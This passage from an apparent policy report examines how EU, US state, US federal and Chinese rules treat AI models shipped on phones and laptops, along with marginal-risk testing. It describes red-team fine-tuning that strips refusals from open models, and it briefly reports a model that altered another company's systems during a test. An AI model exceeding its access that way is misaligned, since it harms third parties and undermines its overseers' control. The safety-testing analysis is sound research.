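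Other ways of making a small model are less favourable to the developer. If it starts from existing weights, for instance by cutting parts out of a flagship model and training what remains, it has to count the compute used to produce those weights. If it only quantizes the flagship, the Commission regards the result as the same model, with the same systemic-risk status. A company that quantized its flagship to run on a laptop would therefore have all the same duties for that version.

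The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as having systemic risk, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Being installed on hundreds of millions of devices probably isn't enough by itself. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, but it covers only dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities.

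### Security duties for a systemic-risk model

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so it almost certainly doesn't cover any of the phone models above. The chapter would become important if a company shipped a much more powerful model on a device or fit its flagship model onto one.

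Companies that sign the chapter promise to protect a model's weights from theft and unauthorized release. They have to plan for outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The drafters assume that these attackers start with no access to the company, whereas someone trying to extract a model from a phone already has the device that stores it.

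The specific protections for "unreleased" weights are also hard to provide on devices that belong to other people:

| Protection in the Code | On customers' devices |
|---|---|
| A secure register of every device that stores a copy | Very difficult for a browser that people can install without an account |
| Controls on copying to devices the company doesn't manage, with alerts | Impossible, since every download is such a copy |
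| Strong encryption in transit and in storage, with keys in a security chip | Possible on many devices, but Chrome's file is unencrypted |
| Decryption only into temporary memory, for legitimate use | Possible, though the owner can often inspect that memory |
| Protected hardware while the model runs, where appropriate | Promising in research, with limits on size and speed |
| Restricted physical access to the machines | Impossible |

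A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives, but it is difficult to imagine a substitute for controlling physical access to the machine.

These duties end once the company has securely deleted the weights, or once the weights have become "publicly available for download." A model is also exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights the public can download. Whether this kind of comparison is sound depends on how well it measures the added risk.

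The exemption would cover most phone-sized models if they had systemic risk, because people can already download larger and more capable ones, such as the biggest Gemma 4. But the drafters don't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model could be worse than a downloadable one at science and better at operating other software. A model that only matches the best downloadable one isn't exempt, because it isn't inferior.

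### Is Chrome's model file "publicly available for download"?

The drafters did not define this phrase, and Chrome's model file is a good test of what it covers. The question is hypothetical for now because Gemini Nano is very unlikely to have systemic risk, but the answer would decide how the Code treats a more powerful model delivered the same way.

On a literal reading, the file qualifies because Google's servers send it unencrypted to anyone with Chrome and a good enough computer. Google would no longer have to protect the weights after the rollout began, and other companies could use the model as a comparison to exempt weaker models of their own.

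On a narrower reading, the phrase means that a company has deliberately published the weights for people to take. Other wording in the Code gives this some support. Its list of ways to let outside evaluators examine a model lists company-supplied hardware separately from public download, and a phone with a model inside looks more like the hardware. Another passage treats delaying the public download as a way to stage a release, which suggests a deliberate decision. Google's terms also forbid extracting the weights, so anyone who copies them out does so without permission.

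Under the narrower reading, Google would have to protect every copy on every customer's computer, and the plain file would breach the Code as soon as Chrome installed it. If someone copied the weights, Google might also have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. However, the Code defines such theft as taking weights from "secure storage," and a folder in Chrome probably does not qualify.

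Lawyers interpreting EU rules usually consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this method, along with the principle that a rule should have a practical effect, to a different part of the Code. For Chrome's file, the ordinary meaning favours the literal reading and the surrounding text slightly favours the narrower one.

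The rule's purpose can support either reading. Security duties make little sense once anyone can have the weights, but a company shouldn't be able to end them by storing the weights carelessly. The literal reading seems better for an unencrypted file, provided the company has to justify the rollout beforehand as a full public release. The narrower reading fits a phone model better if the encryption works.

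Strangers uploaded Gemini Nano to Hugging Face in 2024, so the public could download that version, whatever Google intended. If "publicly available" includes leaked copies, the phrase has an even stranger effect, because a thief could end a company's security duties for a model by posting its weights online, and exempt every weaker model too.

The Code's safety duties continue on either reading of "download". Companies promise safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy." Their tests must use methods at least as good as those of the likely attackers. A phone model that relies on trained refusals would have trouble meeting these duties, because people can easily remove the refusals. This would be the strongest ground for stopping a company from putting a systemic-risk model on phones.

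### Comparing a shipped model with a safe one

The Code also lets a company do less testing and reporting for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model." The reference must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about how the reference works, which the Code assumes if the company made it, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

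The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on tests of general ability and of the particular danger. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the company can skip outside evaluations of that danger and some of its regular reporting. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

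A company might want to use its own hosted model as the reference for a phone version. The two could have identical scores, since running a model on a phone doesn't add to its knowledge. But the hosted model has monitoring, account bans and filters that the phone's owner can't turn off. The phone version lacks these protections, which should rule out the comparison. An older open-weight model would be a better reference, because people can already run it without such protections.

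Unlike the exemption from security duties, this comparison requires examining the specific danger and the safeguards, so finding one stronger model on Hugging Face isn't enough.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the package did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

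The Office can now demand information, test models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or recall it from the EU market. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a model in Chrome, Google could carry out most of a recall by having the browser delete its copies, but it couldn't delete copies that people had extracted.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests show that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that weren't already talking to the Office informally.

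Public attention has since been on the largest hosted models. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. He also described an open letter urging the EU to check companies' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The same criticism applies to phone models, since only the developer knows how many tokens it used or how much text a parent model wrote for the small one.

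The Commission is also drafting procedures for fines. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

None of these reported steps deals specifically with models on devices or clarifies what "publicly available for download" means. Even without new guidance, the AI Office could use its existing powers to ask Google for Gemini Nano's technical documentation and the company's estimate of the training compute.

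## How US rules and Chinese export controls treat shipped weights

In the EU, a company that puts its own model inside a phone app has placed the model on the market. In California and New York, the company has "deployed" the model only if training it took far more computing power than training any phone model. US export rules briefly depended on whether a company had published the weights, and China's draft controls depend mostly on whether restricted technology leaves the country.

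### What counts as deploying a model in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about those models and about how the developers handle catastrophic risks. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines deploying a model as offering it to someone outside the company for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." Shipping a model on a phone is therefore deploying it, even if the licence forbids copying, because the buyer can use the model. Hosting a model or publishing its weights also counts.

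The definition excludes models that a developer shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them. Google's release of its robot model to trusted testers would probably qualify for this exception if the law applied to the model at all.

California's SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover on-device models, because it applies only to a "frontier model," a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. By the European Commission's formula, training a typical phone model takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/140 of that threshold. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced falls short by a factor of at least 28.

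To cross the line by the same formula, with 30 trillion training tokens, a standard language model would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10¹²) ≈ 556 billion parameters

At 4 bits each, those weights would take up 278 GB. Some expensive workstations could hold a model that size, but no phone could.

SB 53 requires any developer of a frontier model to publish a short transparency report when it deploys one, covering things like intended uses and restrictions. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Apple, Google and Microsoft earn far more than that, but a company's revenue doesn't determine whether its phone model is a frontier model.

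The narrow scope was deliberate. In their analysis of the bill, California Assembly staff described its target as developers who use "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power." The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year, but its job is to keep them aimed at the frontier, so the updates seem unlikely to cover phone models.

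### New York's short-lived rule on distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, came closer to covering phone models. As signed, it applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to models distilled from them that cost more than $5 million in computing. The law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under the Act as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities."

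Both conditions would have let most phone models through. A model that is much weaker than its parent arguably doesn't have similar capabilities. On cost, suppose the developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour and each one sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The typical phone model would take:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds, or 500,000 chip-hours

That comes to about $1 million. On the same assumptions, AFM 3 Core Advanced could have cost up to $5 million, which is the limit. The total could be higher if the cost of generating its training data counts.

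New York never applied this version, and in March 2026 it replaced the Act's text, dropping the distillation clause and the $100 million test. The law firm Cooley says in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the new definition was "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

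Neither state's law now mentions distillation. Both count the compute for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. On a natural reading, if a company shrinks its flagship by cutting parts out and retraining the rest, the flagship's compute counts because the company has modified an earlier model, but it doesn't count if the company trains a new small model on the flagship's answers. The EU often counts the compute a parent model uses to write training data, but neither state's law mentions it.

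Companies that want to ship a model on phones can therefore stay well outside both laws by shipping a distilled version. This is reasonable as long as distilled models remain weak, but the compute used to train a distilled model is a poor measure of what it learned from the original.

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or runs it at least partly in New York State. A shipped model runs wherever its owner takes the laptop, so a large enough one would fall under the Act once someone ran it there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on other people's models aren't frontier developers, so an app maker that bundles Gemma would not be one.

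### What the states would require of a shipped frontier model

If a company did ship a frontier model on devices, parts of these laws would be awkward to apply. For example, large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights," but neither law defines "unreleased." OpenAI's framework has the same gap.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. A customer who copies weights from a laptop in breach of the product's terms arguably lacks authorization, even though the company put the file there. If someone then used the copy to hurt people, the developer would probably have to report it, within 15 days in California. The text on the New York State Senate site sets a 72-hour limit and penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million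 for later ones.

California's SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models. This is the closest the law comes to addressing a model like Gemini Nano.

Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can already find in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model." This limits a common defence of shipping, because a developer can argue that the information is already in a textbook but not that another company's downloadable model already provides it.

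### "Widely available" and "published" in federal rules

The federal government has twice written rules that depended on whether the public had a model's weights, and later withdrew both.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with "widely available model weights." The order gave posting weights on the internet as an example and set no minimum number of copies. Weights in hundreds of millions of browsers would be widely available in the ordinary sense under any licence, though the drafters were presumably thinking of public downloads.

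Size would have excluded most phone models anyway. The order's "dual-use foundation models" had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be capable of, or easily adapted to, tasks that seriously threaten security. NTIA's 2024 report on the subject referred to a threshold of 10 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion, and Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan, with 14 billion, exceed that, but they would also have had to be dangerous enough. NTIA said that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" also belonged in the discussion. These tools help scientists design proteins and other biological systems. The same reasoning would apply to a small language model that was unusually good at something dangerous.

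President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued its AI diffusion rule, which introduced the first US export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some allies. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

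US export regulations treat technology as published when its owner has made it available "to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Gemini Nano's weights are unpublished under this definition because Google's terms forbid copying the model. If Google had put a frontier model in Chrome on the same terms, its weights would also have been unpublished, however many people had the file, and sending the file to a laptop in another country would probably have been an export. If Google had instead published those weights under an open licence, it would not have needed a government licence to export them.

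That makes some sense for a trade rule, since a government can't usefully control the export of something anyone may copy. It works badly as a way of limiting misuse, because a criminal can ignore the licence. The problem never arose in practice, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

### Whether open-weight models should face federal review

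By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of frontier models before release, but had published very little about how it worked. MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open-weight models were apparently exempt. He considered the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that refused to cooperate risked export controls or other intervention.

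MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They were lobbying against a separate proposal by some officials to restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a mistake, but thinks they should go through the same review as closed ones.

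MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark models. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted model in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing company's configuration error gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August. It was also planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy describes the exemption, Meta could release 1.2 without a review, even though it could fix or withdraw only the hosted model if something went wrong.

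Reviewers can test an open-weight model with its refusals already removed. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the common objection that review is pointless because people can strip out the model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through distillation or fine-tuning, which is weak because a provider can inspect fine-tuning on its own servers.

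Others object that the government could never enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy answers that most people get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach both. This is convincing for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which few people can run at home. But a phone model is about 4 GB, fits on a memory stick and needs no server, so a ban would mostly stop people who made little effort to get it.

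MacCarthy doesn't discuss closed models inside products, and whether the exemption covers them depends on its wording. If it covers only weights a company deliberately publishes, a closed frontier model in an app would still need a review. If it covers any weights the public can obtain, a company could avoid review by shipping its model in a browser. The first version would be safer, but it would still give companies an incentive to publish their weights openly. The models companies now ship on devices are probably too weak to need review.

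### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Companies can't export anything in the list's "prohibited" category and need a licence to export anything in the "restricted" one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but doesn't cover giving foreigners API access to them.

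A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Models trained on what the government classes as "important data" are also restricted, and those trained on the more sensitive "core data" are prohibited. A phone model with 4 billion parameters has one five-hundredth of the 2 trillion parameters in the second test, and it very likely would not meet the other tests either.

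Rong links the controls to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for over $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. The case helps explain why the draft focuses more on who ends up owning the technology than on what an individual user might do with it.

The announcement by China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), exempts technology that has already entered the public domain, for instance through open-source release. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both have over 2 trillion parameters, are therefore exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold, but its weights are private, so the exemption doesn't cover it. A restricted model that a company publishes in future would still need a licence, but 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports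 that the licence would be automatic.

### A restricted Chinese model inside a foreign app

Unlike US lawmakers, the Chinese government has commented directly on models that run on devices. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The spokesperson said the controls on large models cover localized deployment overseas, but not access through APIs, apps and websites or "lightweight" deployment on local devices.

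A Chinese phone maker doesn't need a licence to sell phones abroad that carry a lightweight version of a restricted model. The spokesperson didn't define "lightweight," and any conclusions about harder cases are inferences.

The exemption seems to conflict with the spokesperson's test, because the weights do leave China when someone abroad buys the phone. One possible explanation is that a lightweight version no longer contains the restricted technology. A model with 2 trillion parameters would take up 1 TB at 4 bits each, so any model that fits on a phone must be much smaller, and is probably below every threshold. Another possibility is that the phone counts as a product, since the spokesperson also said the controls don't cover products made using the listed technologies.

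The boundary is less clear for bigger machines. Suppose a Chinese company sells a foreign law firm a workstation with a closed 556-billion-parameter model installed. If training took 10²⁶ operations, the model is restricted. The workstation is a local device, but a 278 GB model is hardly lightweight, so an official could reasonably treat the sale as localized deployment.

Who makes the app may also matter. If a foreign developer wanted to include a lightweight version of a restricted model in its own app, the Chinese lab would first have to give the developer the weights and license it to use them. Rong lists licensing a restricted technology for use abroad among the things the draft controls. But the app would run the model on users' devices, which the spokesperson said was outside the controls. The case for treating this as controlled licensing seems stronger if the file still contains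 restricted technology, because the developer could study it, modify it or pass it on before any user installed the app. If the lightweight version is below the thresholds, the controls wouldn't apply to it.

The spokesperson's exemption refers only to the controls on large models, but agent technology can be restricted for what it does, regardless of the model's size. It meets one of the tests Rong lists if it supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more. A phone assistant that operates other apps might meet that test long before its model reached 2 trillion parameters. The maker could argue that the phone is a product, but the exemption for on-device models wouldn't obviously help.

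The list is not final, but since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The spokesperson's answer about devices concerned the period after the final list takes effect, so a cautious company might ask the ministry before shipping. Public comments closed on 15 November.

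### What triggers each rule

The last column imagines a closed model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that a company installs on customers' machines.

| Rule | Status | Main trigger | Typical phone model | Closed frontier model in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Compute, then availability to others | Not covered | Deployed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Compute, then a link to New York | Not covered | Deployed |
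| 2023 executive order | Revoked January 2025 | Wide availability of the weights of large, dangerous models | Too small | Arguably "widely available" |
| 2025 US export rule | Rescinded | Compute, then sending unpublished weights abroad | Not covered | Exported if it leaves the US |
| 2026 federal review | Voluntary; few public details | Apparently frontier capability, unless the weights are open | Probably not covered | Unclear |
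| China's draft controls | Proposed October 2026 | Restricted technology leaving China | Probably not restricted | Outside the large-model controls if "lightweight"; otherwise probably exported |

Only the Chinese draft takes much account of who controls the weights, and it does so inconsistently. A company that runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad needs an automatic licence, a lighter requirement chosen because the spokesperson considered the risk relatively controllable. A company that puts a lightweight version on a foreign customer's phone needs no licence under the large-model controls, even though the customer can keep that copy forever.

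## Marginal risk when similar small models can already be downloaded

A withdrawn US export rule, Google's safety framework and the EU's Code of Practice all make allowances for models weaker than those on public download sites. The reasoning is that releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally good one. Researchers call this added danger the release's marginal risk.

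### Harm with the model, minus harm without it

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected amounts of harm:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model ships − expected harm if people have only the baseline

The baseline is whatever models and tools people already have. Expected harm depends on how many people try to misuse a model, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose *N*₀ people misuse the baseline and each succeeds with probability *p*₀. If the company ships its model, *N*₁ people try and each succeeds with probability *p*₁. Each success does damage *D*. The difference then splits into two parts:

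marginal risk = *N*₀(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*D* + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)*p*₁*D*

The marginal risk of shipping a model includes both the extra success of people who would have misused some model anyway and the harm from people who attempt misuse only because the company shipped this one. Comparing its test scores with those of a model that can already be downloaded helps estimate the first part but not the second.

Shipping a model on devices can increase harm even when an equally good model can already be downloaded. If 1,000 fraudsters use the downloadable model and 1% of them succeed, there are 10 successful frauds. A company then ships its own model inside a popular product, and 200 more people try fraud because the tool is already on their laptops. At the same success rate, there are now 12 successful frauds, a 20% increase in harm.

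Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A phone model may add no risk compared with Gemma 4 but a good deal compared with a search engine. Under California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk, for instance, a developer can't count other companies' models as part of the baseline.

### Six steps from 2024

The idea became common in arguments about open-weight models, before anyone was shipping language models in browsers on a large scale. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces it to a policy brief that invited people to judge open models relative to closed ones or to older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the brief's suggestion into a method, which they adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. It has six steps:

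1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Present evidence of what open models add.
5. Work out how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to assess seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that the incomplete studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

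They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. Fake sexual images of real people posed a considerable marginal risk in their view. People had been making such images in Photoshop for years, but open models could learn to depict a specific person, and someone with no skill could then use them. The existence of an older tool for the same harm is therefore a weak defence of releasing a model if the older tool is much harder to use.

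The method's inventors acknowledged that it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The US government took up the approach in 2024. NTIA concluded that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It found the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain and thought phishing might be the most significant near-term problem. The weapons finding soon became outdated. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

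### The argument for shipping

Applied to a model on a phone or laptop, the argument has two premises:

1. The shipped model can do no more for a malicious user than some model that the user could download.
2. Anyone who would misuse the shipped model would otherwise find and use the downloadable one.

If both are true, shipping the model doesn't change how many people try or how often they succeed, so the marginal risk is about zero.

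The argument that extracted weights add little risk is strongest for Gemini Nano 4, because anyone can download Gemma 4 E4B, the model its "Full" version is based on. Extracting Nano's weights from a phone takes extra work and yields a similar model in a less convenient format.

A similar downloadable model means a new one adds little risk only if the two are about equally capable at each dangerous skill, including after hostile fine-tuning. Similar average scores don't establish that. The downloadable model also has to run on hardware the malicious user can get. A model that needs a rack of data-center chips is a poor substitute for one that runs on a laptop.

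### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of the first premise. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

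In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which reward a model for the behaviour the trainer wants.

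The researchers first rewarded the larger model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

To assess absolute risk, OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with its hosted model o3. Because o3 was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 was probably below the threshold too. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which people could already download.

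| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the strongest, often by little |
| Outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
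| Simulated networks to break into | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability level, and the company published the weights.

The first premise was not strictly true of gpt-oss. On one test, of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, it beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin even before the hostile training. OpenAI judged the difference too small to matter.

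The study's known weaknesses could make it overstate or understate the risk that gpt-oss adds. The team didn't fine-tune the rival models, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also measured risk only by test scores, though they noted that a model might add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune.

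The team fine-tuned only the larger model because it was more capable. A phone maker could save effort the same way. If Google ran this test on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and found nothing alarming, that would be good evidence that the much weaker phone versions aren't alarming either.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines, an AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Neither is a phone model. According to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model has 276 billion parameters, and its compressed version needs at least 180 GB of memory on data-center chips.

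Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. The company ran its own checks for weapons, hacking, other misuse and harmful content in 17 languages. It gave four outside organisations early access to look for problems, and one of them, the nonprofit FAR.AI, handled weapons and hacking. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the dangerous-capability tests on them.

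In Thinking Machines' tests, both models did about as well as other open-weight models. Outside testers found nothing that would meaningfully raise risk above that of existing open models. With their refusals removed, the models gave no new help with weapons or hacking. The company concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk.

General test results support Thinking Machines' claim that people could already download models stronger than Inkling. In the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scores 63.8% on a set of command-line tasks, while the open-weight GLM 5.2 scores 82.7%. On the GPQA science questions, Inkling scores 87.2% and Kimi K2.6 scores 91.1%.

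Thinking Machines has published less evidence than OpenAI, though. It gave no scores for its weapons and hacking tests and didn't name the open models it compared Inkling with, so outsiders can't see how close the comparison was. The hostile training it describes was also milder, since it trained its models to comply with harmful requests, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in the dangerous subjects. This difference matters less for Inkling than it would for a leading model, because an attacker willing to train a model in those subjects would probably start from a stronger one.

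Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's accessibility, or its ability to handle images and sound, might make harmful abilities easier to use even if they weren't new. This question is especially relevant to products. Thinking Machines called the finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier "important but not sufficient."

### The same test for a phone model

Phishing is a sensible first threat to consider for a phone model, because even a small model can write a convincing email. The assumed attacker has an ordinary laptop and no special training. Phishing was common long before language models, and email services already filter it, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The assessment then needs evidence of what the shipped model adds.

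Gemma 4 gives a rough idea of the baseline. Google DeepMind reports its scores on science questions and on a simulated retail customer-service job that requires using software tools. The firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many tests into a single index.

| Downloadable model | Science questions | Retail job with tools | Index, April 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.4% | 29.4% | 15 | 2.58 GB |
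| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6% | 57.5% | 19 | 3.65 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.3% | 86.4% | 39 | About 15.5 GB at 4 bits |

Gemini Nano 4 Full should be close to the middle row. Someone with a good gaming computer can run the model in the bottom row or Qwen3.5 27B, a Chinese model of similar size that scored slightly higher on the index, at 42. A phone model is less capable than either. Someone with only a modest laptop can download E4B itself. In both cases, the first part of the marginal risk is about zero.

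Models from other companies need to be compared with open models of similar size. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B highest among open models of up to 4 billion parameters. Apple could compare its 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core with those two. The larger AFM 3 Core Advanced might be closer to the Gemma 4 version that has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion at a time, although that version needs far more working memory than a phone has.

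These scores are only a first check, because none of them measures skill at phishing or any other harmful task. A proper test would remove the refusals from both the shipped model and similar downloadable models, train all of them for the harmful task, and compare the results. It would use the versions people would run. Artificial Analysis, which tests phone models in versions stored at 4 bits or fewer, says that published results for small models often don't describe the compressed file.

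This would cost much less than OpenAI's test. Removing the refusals from a model this small costs very little, and the hostile training would take far less computing than for a 120-billion-parameter model. A company that ships a model to a hundred million people can afford such a test.

### When the baseline is already unsafe

The marginal risk from a new model can be small even when the total risk is very large. Suppose downloadable models already help criminals steal $1 billion a year, and a new one would raise that by 1%. The marginal risk is $10 million a year, which a company might well call small, but victims would be losing $1.01 billion a year in total.

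Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that holding back the new model would save only the $10 million, which is a good reason not to blame one phone maker for the whole problem. But the reply holds only if the older models stay available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that taking a model off hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though determined ones can find other copies. If a similar model is already on every new laptop, taking down the downloadable one achieves much less, so shipping the model makes the existing risk harder to reduce.

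The marginal-risk argument also gives each developer a reason to follow the least careful one, because once somebody publishes a dangerous model, every equally dangerous model released after it has a low marginal risk.

Comparisons of marginal risk don't limit total risk. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said companies or regulators must set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk properly. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 partly served that purpose. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues recommended in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers suspend the release of any open-weight model that crosses a "red line," meaning an unacceptable outcome such as serious help with biological threats. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, produced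 the framework.

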